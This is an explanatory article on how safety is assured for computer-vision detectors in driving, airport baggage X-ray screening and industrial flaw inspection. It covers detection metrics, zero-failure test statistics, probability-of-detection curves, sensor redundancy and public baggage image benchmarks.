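# Safety-critical computer vision: how perception is assured in vehicles, baggage screening and industrial inspection

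## What it means to assure a vision system

Safety-critical computer vision is the use of image-analysis software in work where a mistake can injure or kill someone. Vehicles use it to find pedestrians, airports use it to find weapons in X-ray images of bags, and manufacturers use it to find cracks and cavities in parts that must not break. The software is now nearly always a neural network, a program that developers train by adjusting a very large number of internal weights using labelled example images. No programmer writes down what a pedestrian or a crack looks like, so nobody can check the program by reading its rules. Developers instead publish accuracy figures, which are useful, but a detector can score well on all of them and still be dangerous.

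### Three tasks

A driver-assistance or self-driving system receives camera images, called frames, usually ten or more a second. Many vehicles also carry radar or a laser distance sensor called lidar. Perception software marks the people, cyclists and vehicles in each frame. Planning software then predicts where they will go and chooses whether to steer, brake or carry on. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that the planner cannot reliably avoid an obstacle that perception missed, misplaced or marked as too small, unless it drives so cautiously that it drives poorly.

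A baggage screener looks at X-ray images of trays and clears or rejects each one. A rejection usually leads to a hand search. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that screeners often take only about six seconds over an image. The contents of bags follow no pattern, so the screener has little idea where to look, and nearly every bag is harmless. Detection software helps by drawing boxes around suspected items.

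Factories and maintenance shops use nondestructive evaluation (NDE) to look for flaws in a part without damaging it, for example by X-ray or ultrasound. Castings can contain gas cavities, shrinkage holes, cracks and trapped slag. Rafiei, Raitoharju and Iosifidis (2022), in *Computer Vision on X-ray Data in Industrial Production and Security Applications*, note that such defects can lead to catastrophic failure of critical components, and that an unstable welding current, voltage or speed can leave defects in a joint. Unlike scissors in a baggage scan, a crack has no standard outline, so some inspection programs only sort images into sound and defective, and others trace the flaw pixel by pixel. Many draw boxes around flaws, as the programs in cars and baggage scanners do around objects.

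### From an image to a list of boxes

An object detector takes an image and outputs a list of rectangular boxes, each with a class such as "pedestrian" or "knife" and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. The score ranks the boxes, but it can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that, for example, boxes scored 0.8 are right about 80% of the time.

The raw output of many detectors contains many near-duplicate boxes, because every candidate box that covers most of an object scores well. In a face-finding example in the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 boxes pass the score cut-off and a clean-up step reduces them to two, one for each face. The step keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set amount, and repeats with the boxes that remain. If two people are walking close together in a street, it can delete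 the box for one of them. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (2026) explains that newer detectors built on the transformer, the network design behind language models, skip this step because they learn to predict one box per object directly.

The remaining boxes still include many weak guesses, so the detector discards any that score below a confidence threshold. Developers choose this threshold using images set aside for tuning. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting dangerous currents off beaches, uses the threshold that maximizes each model's F2, a score that counts misses more heavily than false alarms. Weighting these errors differently would give a different threshold and, in effect, a different detector.

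To mark the output right or wrong, testers compare it with boxes that people drew by hand. They measure overlap by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

$$\mathrm{IoU} = \frac{|D \cap G|}{|D \cup G|}$$

Here D is the detector's box and G is the hand-drawn one. If a person's hand-drawn box is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the left, the boxes share 3,000 pixels and together cover 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, give 0.5 and 0.7 as the usual cut-offs. The detector's box counts as a correct detection at 0.5, but at 0.7 it counts as a false alarm and the person counts as a miss.

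The detection rate, which machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of targets present that the detector reports. Precision is the share of its reports that are correct. Suppose that 100 people appear in the test images. At a threshold of 0.5 the detector draws 95 boxes, of which 85 are right, so recall is 85% and precision is 89%. At 0.2 it might draw 150 boxes, of which 95 are right, so recall rises to 95% and precision falls to 63%.

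Average precision (AP) sums up this trade-off. *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (Oksuz, Cam and colleagues, 2018) describes it as the area under the curve of precision against recall, plotted as the threshold varies. The mean of that area over all classes is mean average precision (mAP). Many benchmarks also average over several IoU cut-offs, which lowers the score. *GTR* (2026) reports 59.4 out of 100 for its largest model on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, which is a leading result for a detector fast enough for live video. This score does not mean that the model misses 40% of objects. It also does not show how the detector performs at the single threshold used in service.

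### How an X-ray image forms

A camera records light that bounces off surfaces. An X-ray scanner records how much of a beam gets through, and *XSeg* (2026) gives the law that governs this:

$$I = I_0 \, e^{-\mu(E,Z)\,d}$$

I₀ is the intensity entering the object, I is the intensity leaving it, and d is its thickness. The attenuation coefficient μ depends on the X-ray energy E and the material's atomic number Z (the number of protons in each atom). A single image cannot distinguish thick plastic from thin steel, since both may let through the same share of the beam.

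A dual-energy scanner takes one image with low-energy X-rays and one with high-energy X-rays. At low energy, most of the loss comes from the photoelectric effect, in which an atom absorbs the X-ray photon. This effect grows steeply with atomic number. At high energy, most of the loss comes from Compton scattering, in which the photon bounces off an electron, and atomic number matters much less. If I₀ and I are the X-ray intensities before and after passing through an object, the logarithm of I₀/I equals the material's attenuation coefficient μ times its thickness d. Dividing the low-energy value by the high-energy value therefore cancels the thickness and leaves a ratio that depends only on the material. The machine uses this ratio to estimate an effective atomic number and look up a colour, as Akcay and Breckon (2020) describe in *Towards Automatic Threat Detection*. In the standard scheme,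 orange marks organic material, including food, clothing and most explosives, blue marks metal, and green marks materials in between.

Problems arise when two objects lie in the path of the same ray, because their losses add. Suppose, for illustration, that an organic block has logarithmic losses of 1.2 at low energy and 1.0 at high energy, and a metal plate has losses of 2.0 and 1.0. Their ratios are 1.2 and 2.0. Where the plate lies over the block, the scanner records 3.2 and 2.0, a ratio of 1.6, which matches neither object. Donnelly and colleagues report that an organic object over a metal one may appear on the screen in the middle colour, green, which screeners can generally regard as the least threatening of the three. Both objects are still in the image, unlike a car hidden behind another, but the detector or the screener has to separate them.

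A second view from another angle helps, and so does computed tomography (CT), which builds a three-dimensional image, but most machines in service take a single view, according to *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* (2025). Colour is less of a problem in industrial inspection, because a part made of one material needs only one X-ray energy. A cavity lets more of the beam through and shows up as a change in brightness. But a thin crack lying across the beam barely reduces the thickness of material the beam passes through, so it may hardly show.

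### The vocabulary of safety

The International Organization for Standardization's standard on the safety of driving functions (ISO, 2022) defines a hazard as a potential source of harm that comes from the hazardous behaviour of the vehicle. Because the definition concerns the vehicle's behaviour, missing a pedestrian is not yet a hazard, but driving towards a person on a crossing without slowing is. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. If a shuttle at walking pace and a car at 60 km/h overlook people equally often, the car carries the greater risk because its collisions are more likely to kill.

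Older safety engineering dealt mostly with things that break. A vision system can behave dangerously even when every part works, and the circumstance that sets this off is called a triggering condition. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. Distribution shift is a broader concept, a difference between the images used to train a model and those it processes in use. A detector trained on summer streets undergoes such a shift when used in a snowy winter, whether or not any particular scene causes an error.

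Developers limit both problems by restricting a driving system to its operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it is designed to work. For example, ASAM's *OpenODD Concept Paper* describes a motorway system restricted to four-lane divided roads in dry weather. In its guidance *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, the University of York asks developers to show that the vehicle is safe inside those conditions, that it detects when they no longer hold, and that it then reaches a safe state or hands control to a driver. The motorway system, for example, would have to detect when rain starts.

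*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) defines assurance, following an earlier ISO standard, as grounds for justified confidence that a claim is true. A developer who claims that a detector finds pedestrians in time must be able to show a sceptical outsider why to believe it. The developer does this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) illustrates one small step of such an argument. It starts with the requirement that, when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector identifies pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. It then turns this into a requirement that no box the network draws around a person be more than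 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that holds the whole person. Engineers can test the box requirement on images, but the safety case has to argue that meeting it is enough to meet the original requirement.

### Two detectors with the same score

Suppose a car's camera records ten frames a second, and a test video contains 1,000 appearances of pedestrians, where an appearance is one person in one frame. Detector A misses 20 appearances, in single frames scattered through the video, of people more than 80 metres away. Detector B also misses 20, but in consecutive frames, so for two seconds it fails to detect a woman who has stepped off the kerb 25 metres ahead. Both detectors have a recall of 98%. Neither raises a false alarm, so precision is 100% at every level of recall they reach, and the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.98 for both.

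Twenty frames last two seconds. At 50 km/h the car covers 28 metres in that time and reaches the woman before detector B detects her. Detector A misses a distant person for a tenth of a second and detects the person again in the next frame.

The example is invented, but Mao, Yang and Dally (2019), in *A Delay Metric for Video Object Detection*, produced nearly the same effect with a real detector. They deleted its first five detections of each object in a set of test videos. Mean average precision fell only from 0.64 to 0.63, while the average delay before an object's first detection rose from 9.0 frames to 13.8. They also tested a common way of saving computation, which analyses every tenth frame fully and carries the result forward through the rest. This method had a higher mean average precision than an undertrained detector that analysed every frame (0.613 against 0.567) but was slightly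 slower to detect new objects, so anyone choosing by that score would have picked the slower one. The clips were general footage, with boats and animals as well as cars, so the effects may differ in size on a street. The cause still applies there, because average precision treats each frame as a separate picture.

Treating each frame separately would do little harm if misses were independent between frames. A detector that finds a person in 90% of frames would then have a 10⁻²⁰ probability of missing the same person in 20 consecutive frames. Mao and colleagues compared a real detector's delays with this kind of model. Most of the delays roughly fitted, but there were substantially more very long delays than the model predicts, which they attributed to "hard instances". This explanation makes physical sense, because whatever makes a person hard to find in one frame, such as dark clothing,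 low sun or a half-hidden body, is still there a tenth of a second later. Multiplying a per-frame miss rate across frames therefore does not give a reliable probability of repeated misses.

Errors also differ in how much harm they can do. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observe in *The missing link* that missing a nearby vehicle may be hazardous while missing a distant one may be harmless, yet average precision counts both errors the same. Average precision also does not account for the direction of an error. Liao and colleagues show two boxes around a truck ahead that have the same IoU, but one places the truck farther away than it is, so a planner that relies on that box will brake late.

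Liao and colleagues compared detectors' scores with the rate of collisions when the detectors drove a simulated car. Mean average precision had a correlation of 0.699 with the collision rate, while a score they designed to penalize boxes that were too far away or failed to cover the object had a correlation of 0.925. Squaring these figures suggests that mean average precision accounts for about half of the variation in collisions, and their own score for about 86%. The comparison was done in simulation, and the researchers had designed the score that did better. Another of their results is harder to attribute to the choice of score. When they retrained a driving model to give more weight to errors on the near side of an object, its collision rate fell by nearly 30%.

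In one simulation by Gamerdinger and colleagues, a test vehicle approaches an intersection and fails to detect a car coming from the left until the car hits it. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stays between 0.76 and 0.93 throughout because the detector finds most of the other traffic. Their safety score falls from 0.74 to 0.04 within 28 frames. They designed that score to give the worst missed object the most weight, and they used a statistical model in place of a real detector, so the case shows only that the two measures can disagree. The measures agreed in most of their scenarios.

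Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. A false alarm produces a box that somebody can check, as when a screener opens the bag and finds a hairdryer. A miss produces the same output as an empty road or a sound weld. The confidence threshold can also hide uncertainty. If the threshold is 0.5, the output omits a person scored at 0.45 and gives no sign that the detection was uncertain. A human screener can reject a bag because it is too cluttered to judge, but a detector cannot do this unless its designers build in that option. Records from daily operation therefore contain many false alarms but omit most misses.

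### Who acts on the output

A missed detection can be fatal or harmless, depending on the circumstances. Salay and colleagues treat the danger as a combination of a driving situation in which some action would cause a crash and a run of perception errors that would lead to that action. In their example, a car is waiting to turn left across traffic. If its detector loses an oncoming vehicle for several frames, the car may pull out in front of it. The same errors at a red light would have no effect.

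In an automatic braking system, software acts on the vision system's output within a fraction of a second, without human review. Radar may detect what the camera missed. Lowering the threshold for detecting pedestrians would find more of them, but the car would also brake for road signs more often, which can cause rear-end crashes, so the designer cannot simply set it low.

At a checkpoint, the screener decides how to act on the software's output, and a false alarm leads to a hand search and annoys passengers. The screener may spot a knife that the software missed, but may also come to rely on the boxes the software draws and look less carefully where there are none. This tendency is known as automation bias, and Hawkins and colleagues want developers to allow for it when they set requirements. A factory inspector usually has more time and can order a second test by another method before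 accepting, repairing or scrapping the part. The effects of an error are delayed, since a blade with a missed crack goes back into an engine and may run for a long time before it breaks.

A claim about safety thus covers the detector, the scenes it meets and whoever acts on its output. No single kind of evidence covers all three, so the safety case has to combine several kinds into one argument. Statistical theory gives the number of trials needed to show that misses are rare. Benchmarks measure errors on stored images, including images that researchers have deliberately degraded. In physical trials, testers drive cars at dummies, send concealed weapons through scanners and inspect test pieces with flaws of known size. Psychologists run experiments on how people use a machine's advice. Mathematical proofs and guarantees cover limited properties of a network. Engineers also test runtime monitors,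 which are programs that check perception while the system is working. Crash investigations, recalls and covert tests reveal failures that earlier checks missed.

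## Statistical theory: how many tests show that misses are rare

An inspection program that finds the crack in each of ten test pieces may be excellent, but a program that finds only 75% of cracks would do the same about once in 18 attempts, because 0.75¹⁰ is about 0.056. Ten tests without a miss therefore rule out only a very poor program.

### The zero-failure bound

Let p be the probability that a detector misses a target, and suppose that testers run n independent trials, so that the result of one trial does not change the odds in another. The probability of no miss at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers want the value of p at which a clean run would be a 5% fluke:

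$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

The approximation n ≈ 3/p works because ln 0.05 is close to −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p. It follows that n trials without a miss show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below about 3/n. For example, 300 trials without a miss support a miss rate below 1%, and 3,000 support one below 0.1%.

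For a miss rate of 10%, the exact formula gives 28.4 flaws, which testers round up to 29. If a detector finds all 29, they can claim with 95% confidence that it detects at least 90% of flaws, because a detector that missed 10% would find all 29 with a probability of only about 0.047 (0.9²⁹). Finding 28 out of 28 would fall just short, because the probability would be 0.052, above the 0.05 limit.

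The 95% is a property of the test procedure. A detector that misses 10% of flaws has a 5% chance of passing, so if a laboratory tests a hundred such detectors, about five will pass, all wrongly. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) warn in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* against extending a trial after a failure in the hope of a better average, because each extension gives a substandard system another chance to pass by luck.

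Even a detector that finds 95% of flaws has only a 23% chance of passing the test by finding 29 out of 29. Testers can decide beforehand to allow one miss, but they then need 46 trials to make the same claim.

### Driving without a death

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the American research institute RAND, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars running day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

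That distance is the minimum, because it assumes the fleet kills nobody. If one death occurred, demonstrating the same claim would take about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars really are 20% safer than human drivers, a developer who wants an 80% chance of proving that they are safer would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same fleet.

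These figures rest on several assumptions, most of which make the task look easier than it is. The first two are that each mile carries the same risk and that what happens on one mile does not affect the next. The test miles must also have the same mix of roads and weather as later use, so 275 million miles in a desert city would not support a claim about driving in snow. The car has to stay the same too, although developers change their software constantly. Finally, Kalra and Paddock treat the human death rate as a fixed, known number, though they point out that it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

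Testing the rate of a more common event takes much less driving. In 2013 there were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and the fleet could show that it matches this rate by driving 3.9 million miles without an injury, which would take about two months. This is one reason studies of real fleets can compare crashes and injuries long before they can compare deaths.

Testing perception alone on recorded images would avoid the driving, but it would require an unaffordable amount of labelling. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, estimated the amount for Germany, where drivers covered about 250 million kilometres per road death in 2019. In their most favourable case, testers label one frame every 10 metres, the car has to be ten times safer than a human driver, and perception errors may account for half of the permitted risk. The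 test then needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost €1.16 trillion, about a third of the country's annual output. Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge that the safety factors are rough guesses, but no reasonable change to them would make the labelling affordable.

### What counts as one test

Misses tend to persist from one video frame to the next, as the long delays that Mao and colleagues measured suggest, so counting every frame as a separate test overstates n. A camera that records ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour, but if all the frames of a recording succeeded or failed together, the whole recording would amount to one test.

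Most cases lie between that extreme and full independence. Statisticians often use this approximation for n frames in recordings of m frames each:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the results of two frames from the same recording, and n_eff is the number of independent tests that would give the same information. With 6,000 frames in recordings of 40 frames each and a correlation of 0.5, n_eff is about 290, so the zero-failure bound rises from 0.05% to about 1%.

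Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, measured how the results of a real evaluation change depending on what counts as an independent test. They tested software that finds cars in lidar data and discards detections above a set level of uncertainty. They checked whether a level chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, would still keep the share of wrong detections within a limit in another, such as rain. Treating every frame as independent, they reached a definite yes or no in 168 of 240 comparisons. When they counted each continuous recording as one test, they reached a definite answer in only 5, all at the loosest limit they tried, 10%.

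One of Patel and Jung's two datasets had 6,019 frames, but these came from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds each, and 67 of the scenes were left for the final test. At the error probability they had chosen, even a flawless result on 67 scenes could not establish an upper limit on the false-detection rate below about 5%. For rain they had at most 12 test scenes, enough for a limit of about 26%. The same arithmetic applies to misses.

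How long errors persist depends on their cause. In an example from Salay and colleagues, a detector misplaces an oncoming car in several successive frames. If the cause is rain disturbing the sensor, each error may arise independently, depending on where the drops are in that frame. If the cause is the way the car's paint reflects, the problem continues for as long as that car is in view.

For a braking system, one approach to one obstacle is a better unit of testing than one frame. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. Its software keeps tracking the vehicle through eight missed frames and drops it at the ninth, and five more misses lead to a crash. A tester who approaches 300 different stopped vehicles and never sees 14 misses in a row can claim only that such a run happens in fewer than 1% of approaches. This claim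 is far weaker than one made by multiplying per-frame miss rates, but it does not assume that misses in different frames are independent.

Baggage tests have the same problem. If a tester sends one knife through a scanner 300 times in the same suitcase, 300 detections show that the machine consistently detects that knife in that suitcase. They don't show whether it would find a ceramic knife, or the same knife standing on edge behind a laptop. Turning the bag a little between passes adds some information, but much less than testing a new knife in a new bag.

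### One threat in a million bags

Even when a detector's miss rate is known to be low, almost all of its alarms at a checkpoint are false. Suppose that one bag in a million contains a threat, and that the detector finds 95% of threats and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless bags. In 20 million bags, it would find 19 of the 20 threats and raise about a million false alarms, more than 50,000 for each true one.

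Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any values. If π is the share of bags with a threat, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

$$P(\text{threat} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}$$

With the figures above, this probability is about 1 in 53,000. On a test set in which half of the bags contain threats, the same detector would have a precision of 95%. Precision therefore depends on how common the targets are, and so does every score calculated from it. If a developer picks the confidence threshold that gives the best F-score on such a test set, the threshold will be tuned for a checkpoint where half of the bags contain threats.

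Screeners would almost never see an alarm turn out to be real. A screener who dismissed every alarm would be right 52,999 times out of 53,000 and would have no reason, from daily experience, to stop. Cutting the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 0.5%, would still leave more than 5,000 false alarms for each true one.

A detector can still be useful, and its threshold correct, when only 1 alarm in 53,000 is real. A search is worth making if the probability of a threat, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the cost of the search. Searches are therefore worthwhile on average if a miss costs more than 53,000 times as much as a search, and a bomb on an aircraft easily does. To set the threshold, though, a designer has to apply the rule to the bag that only just triggers an alarm, because that bag is less likely to contain a threat than the average bag that triggers one. Staff numbers may impose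 a stricter limit. A 5% false-alarm rate means searching one harmless bag in 20, and if the lane cannot keep up, staff rush the searches or somebody raises the threshold.

Because genuine threats are so rare, it is also impractical to measure the miss rate from ordinary traffic. Testers would need to screen some 300 million bags to encounter 300 genuine threats, and nobody would find out about most of the misses. Testers therefore have to plant threats, and their results hold for threats like the ones they planted.

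### Detection as a function of flaw size

A single detection rate makes little sense for cracks, because a detector that finds every 5-millimetre crack may find no 0.1-millimetre ones. Inspection engineers instead plot a probability of detection (POD) curve, which gives the chance of finding a flaw as a function of its size a. In a hit-or-miss trial, the record for each flaw is simply 1 for found or 0 for missed. Engineers commonly fit a logistic curve to these records:

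$$\mathrm{POD}(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-\mu)/\sigma}}$$

The curve reaches 50% at size μ, and a smaller σ makes it steeper. Software finds the values of μ and σ that make the observed hits and misses most probable. The size detected 90% of the time is a90 = μ + σ ln 9, or about μ + 2.2σ. If μ is 1.0 mm and σ is 0.2 mm, a90 is about 1.44 mm.

Since μ and σ are estimated from a limited number of flaws, engineers also calculate a lower 95% confidence limit for the curve. The flaw size at which this limit reaches 90% is a90/95. It is always larger than a90, and larger still when the trial has few flaws. Fitting a curve makes better use of test pieces than requiring 29 hits out of 29, because it combines results from flaws of all sizes, typically 60 or more, while the 29 hits cover only one size.

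The US Air Force developed much of this method in the 1970s, when it began to let fatigue cracks grow in aircraft between regular inspections. Bismut and Straub (2021), in *A unifying review of NDE models towards optimal decision support*, trace the 90% and 95% figures, which are still standard, to that period. They report that the choice was arbitrary and reflected how cautious to be and what a testing programme could manage.

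The curve has a physical basis. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis of functional risk curves based on Gaussian processes* (Iooss and Le Gratiet, 2017) describes the classical model, in which the logarithm of an instrument's signal rises linearly with flaw size, plus random scatter. The instrument reports a flaw when the signal exceeds a threshold. This produces an S-shaped curve very close to the logistic one. For a neural network, the confidence score takes the place of the signal.

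Lowering the confidence threshold moves the whole POD curve towards smaller flaws and improves a90/95, but at a threshold of zero the detector reports flaws even in parts that have none. Bismut and Straub note that the usual curves start from a POD of zero for a part with no flaw, which leaves out false alarms. An a90/95 therefore means little without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

The assumption that detection depends mainly on size is also less safe for a learned detector. An echo or an eddy-current signal tends to grow with the flaw, but a network's confidence score need not. A network trained mostly on fine cracks may give a low score to a wide, branching one that any inspector would notice. Its true POD might then level off at 97% for large flaws, while the fitted logistic curve continues towards 100%. Testers can check for this by comparing the curve with the raw hit rate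 in each size band, but they need many large flaws, since even 29 hits out of 29 in the top band are consistent with a 10% miss rate.

Test results can also stop applying when the flaws change. A single detection rate averages over the flaw sizes in the trial, so Bismut and Straub warn that it strictly applies only to flaws with the same distribution. A probability of detection (POD) curve gives a rate for each size, so it doesn't depend on the mix of sizes in the trial, but it still depends on the mix of everything else that affects detection, such as the angle and shape of the flaws.

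### Average flaws and hard ones

An experiment published in November 2026 shows how much those other properties matter. In *Model-Assisted Probability of Detection Studies for Image-Based Human Inspection*, Xia, Meeker and colleagues (2026) simulated X-ray images of a weld containing 105 cracks with random depths, widths and positions. Making that many real cracks would have been very expensive. Five inspectors, two of them inexperienced, examined all the images twice, about a week apart.

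The inspectors made 1,050 judgements of only 105 cracks. Xia and colleagues point out that treating repeat inspections as independent would make the confidence intervals too narrow. They instead modelled the depth at which a given inspector would just detect a given crack, and split the variation in that depth by source. The typical depth was 33.4 microns (thousandths of a millimetre). The standard deviation was 14.9 microns between cracks, 4.1 between inspectors, and 2.1 between one inspector's repeat inspections of the same crack.

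Two cracks of equal depth could differ greatly in visibility. Cracks were harder to see if they were tight or lay under thick or uneven parts of the weld. Turning the X-ray beam by a few degrees can completely remove the contrast of a very tight crack. A neural network receives the same low-contrast image, so size alone is unlikely to predict its detections well either.

An average probability of detection (POD) of 90% for cracks of a given size can mean that each crack has a 90% chance of being found, in which case a second, independent look cuts the misses from 10% to 1%. It can also mean that inspectors always find nine cracks out of ten and never find the tenth, however often they look. The results were much closer to the second case, since the same inspector usually reached the same verdict twice on a given crack.

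Xia and colleagues therefore recommend further work on an earlier proposal that engineers report a low quantile of POD where safety is at stake. This is the detection chance that all but the hardest few per cent of cases exceed. A rough calculation from their estimates shows average POD reaching 90% at a depth of about 53 microns, where the hardest 5% of pairings of crack and inspector have a detection chance below 1%. For 95% of pairings to have at least a 90% chance, the crack has to be about 61 microns deep. An inspection schedule based on the average would assume that inspectors can find cracks that some of them will almost certainly miss.

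The cracks had simple, notch-like shapes, and five inspectors are too few to estimate reliably how much inspectors differ. Trials on real test pieces are needed to cover what the simulation leaves out. But if irregular natural cracks vary more than notches do, the gap between the average and the hard cases will be even wider.

### What redundancy buys

When a required miss rate is too low to prove by testing, engineers often add a second detector. Suppose a camera and a radar each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, and the car brakes if either detects one. If their misses are independent, both will miss 1 obstacle in a million. Under the same assumption, about 3,700 trials of each sensor without a miss would support that figure, while testing the pair as a whole would take 3 million.

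Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's misses have a cause that affects both sensors, perhaps heavy spray or a mud-covered front end. This is a common-cause failure. Both sensors then miss together in 0.05 × 1/1,000 of cases, or 1 in 20,000. Separate misses coincide so rarely that eliminating them would barely change this figure. The pair is still 20 times better than one sensor, but 50 times worse than the 1 in 1,000,000 obtained by multiplying the two miss rates.

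Gottschalk and colleagues describe the same effect using the correlation ρ between the two detectors' errors. If each misses with a small probability p, the probability that both miss is about ρp + p². They then trained pairs of small networks to recognize handwritten letters and everyday objects. The correlation was 0.71 to 0.74 when both networks learned from the same images and 0.57 to 0.66 when they learned from different ones. Giving the networks different designs hardly changed it. At a correlation of 0.6, two detectors that each miss 1 in 1,000 would both miss about 1 in 1,700.

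These were toy networks that made errors on 9% to 34% of images, so the figures may not apply to rare misses by a camera and a radar. In a further test, giving the networks different views of a three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more, though not by enough. The result still undermines the idea that two networks processing the same camera feed count as two safeguards.

Gottschalk and colleagues show that proving two sensors' errors are independent takes about as many joint tests as measuring the pair's failure rate directly, some 3 million in this example. Developers therefore have to make the case for independence mostly through engineering, by listing what could disable both sensors and testing those conditions on purpose. Redundancy also produces more false alarms when either detector can trigger a response. If two independent detectors each raise a false alarm on 5% of harmless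 cases, the combined rate is nearly 10%.

### Cutting the test distance

In 2025, Betschinske and colleagues, at the Technical University of Darmstadt and the car-parts supplier Continental, reviewed ten ways to shorten road trials, one of which is redundancy. They start from ISO's formula, the zero-failure bound in kilometres, which sets the test distance at −ln α divided by the acceptable number of events per kilometre. For 95% confidence, α is 5%. Another way to shorten the test is to accept less confidence. ISO's example uses 67%, and raising that to 99% would more than quadruple the distance. Betschinske and colleagues regard lowering the confidence level without good justification as a serious threat to the test's validity.

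Betschinske and colleagues see more promise in studying what leads up to a failure. Suppose that an emergency braking system is allowed to brake without reason at most once in 10 million kilometres, which would take 30 million kilometres to show directly. The system brakes wrongly only after its software predicts a collision that is not going to happen. If such predictions occur every 10,000 kilometres and no more than 1 in 1,000 leads to braking, the requirement is met. Collecting the 3,000 false predictions needed to show this would also take 30 million kilometres on the road, but developers can reduce the driving by replaying recordings from earlier vehicles, which may already contain thousands of them. The developer must then show that the new car's false predictions resemble the recorded ones, and the researchers found no established way of doing so.

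Another method, extreme value analysis, uses near misses. Engineers record how close each encounter came to a collision, fit a curve to the closest ones and extend it to a distance of zero. In some studies this gave crash rates consistent with traffic statistics after far less driving than counting crashes would require. The method assumes that crashes are more extreme versions of near misses, and the result depends heavily on how the engineers measure closeness. It can also overlook detection failures, because a car that never detects a pedestrian may hit one without having had any near misses first.

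Bayesian methods let developers count earlier knowledge, such as the record of a previous model, towards the testing required, but small software changes can alter a system's behaviour enough to make that record misleading. Some of the apparent reduction in testing can also come from a common starting assumption that gives extra weight to very low failure rates before any test driving.

Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace road driving. Many researchers expect testing with a catalogue of staged or simulated scenarios to become the dominant method. It also depends on road driving, because developers need driving data to discover which situations the catalogue lacks.

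## Image benchmarks: accuracy on stored test images and under changed conditions

A benchmark is a collection of stored images with the correct answers marked by hand and an agreed scoring method. A laboratory can run a detector on thousands of these images in minutes, and another laboratory can repeat the test on the same images. Neither is possible on a road or at a checkpoint, so benchmarks supply much of the published evidence about vision systems.

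### What a held-out score supports

Developers train a detector on one part of the collection and use a second part, the validation images, to choose its design and confidence threshold. They then run the finished detector on test images not used in either step. A detector that had memorized its training images would do badly on the test images, so a good score shows that it has learned something more general.

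How general depends on where the test images came from. If they are a random sample of one summer's bags from one airport scanner, the score estimates performance on that summer's other bags. The uncertainty of the estimate is easy to calculate. With 1,140 independent test bags, each holding one item, and a detection rate of 94%, the 95% margin of error is about 1.4 percentage points:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.94 \times 0.06}{1140}} \approx 0.014$$

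This margin accounts only for chance in which images were sampled. It would still be 1.4 points if the airport bought a different scanner the next year and the true detection rate fell to 70%.

How developers divide images between the training and test sets also affects measured accuracy. If someone scans a packed suitcase four times, turning it slightly each time, a random division will often put some of the scans in the training set and others in the test set. The detector is then tested on images very similar to those it was trained on. *A Benchmark Dataset for Concealed Improvised Explosive Device Detection* (Takele, Velayudhan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping every image of a given dummy device, packed in a given way, in the same set.

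Scores also drift upwards when many teams use the same test images for years. Each team publishes its best attempt, and part of the winner's lead is luck with those images.

### The public baggage collections

Airports rarely release their images, so researchers depend on a few public collections. The table lists the main ones and three that appeared in 2025 and 2026.

| Collection | Images | Classes | Origin of the images |
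|---|---|---|---|
| SIXray (2019) | 1,059,231, of which 8,929 show a prohibited item | 6 | Subway stations |
| OPIXray (2020) | 8,885 | 5 | Inspectors at an airport staged the bags |
| PIDray (2021) | 47,677 | 12 | Airport, subway and railway checkpoints, with some items deliberately hidden |
| EDS (2022) | 14,219 | 10 | Researchers packed bags and scanned them on three machines |
| STCray (2025) | 46,642 | 21 | Researchers packed bags to a written plan |
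| XSeg (2026) | 98,644 | 30 | Three earlier collections plus further images |
| IEDXray (2026) | 17,360 | 9 | Researchers built dummy explosive devices and used one scanner |

SIXray comes closest to the proportions at a real checkpoint, since fewer than 1% of its images show a prohibited item. *Illicit object detection in X-ray imaging using deep learning techniques* reports that other researchers later searched the million images labelled harmless and found prohibited items in 2,578 of them. The original labels had missed more than a fifth of the images now known to contain a prohibited item. If a detector had found one of those missed items, the result would have counted as a false alarm.

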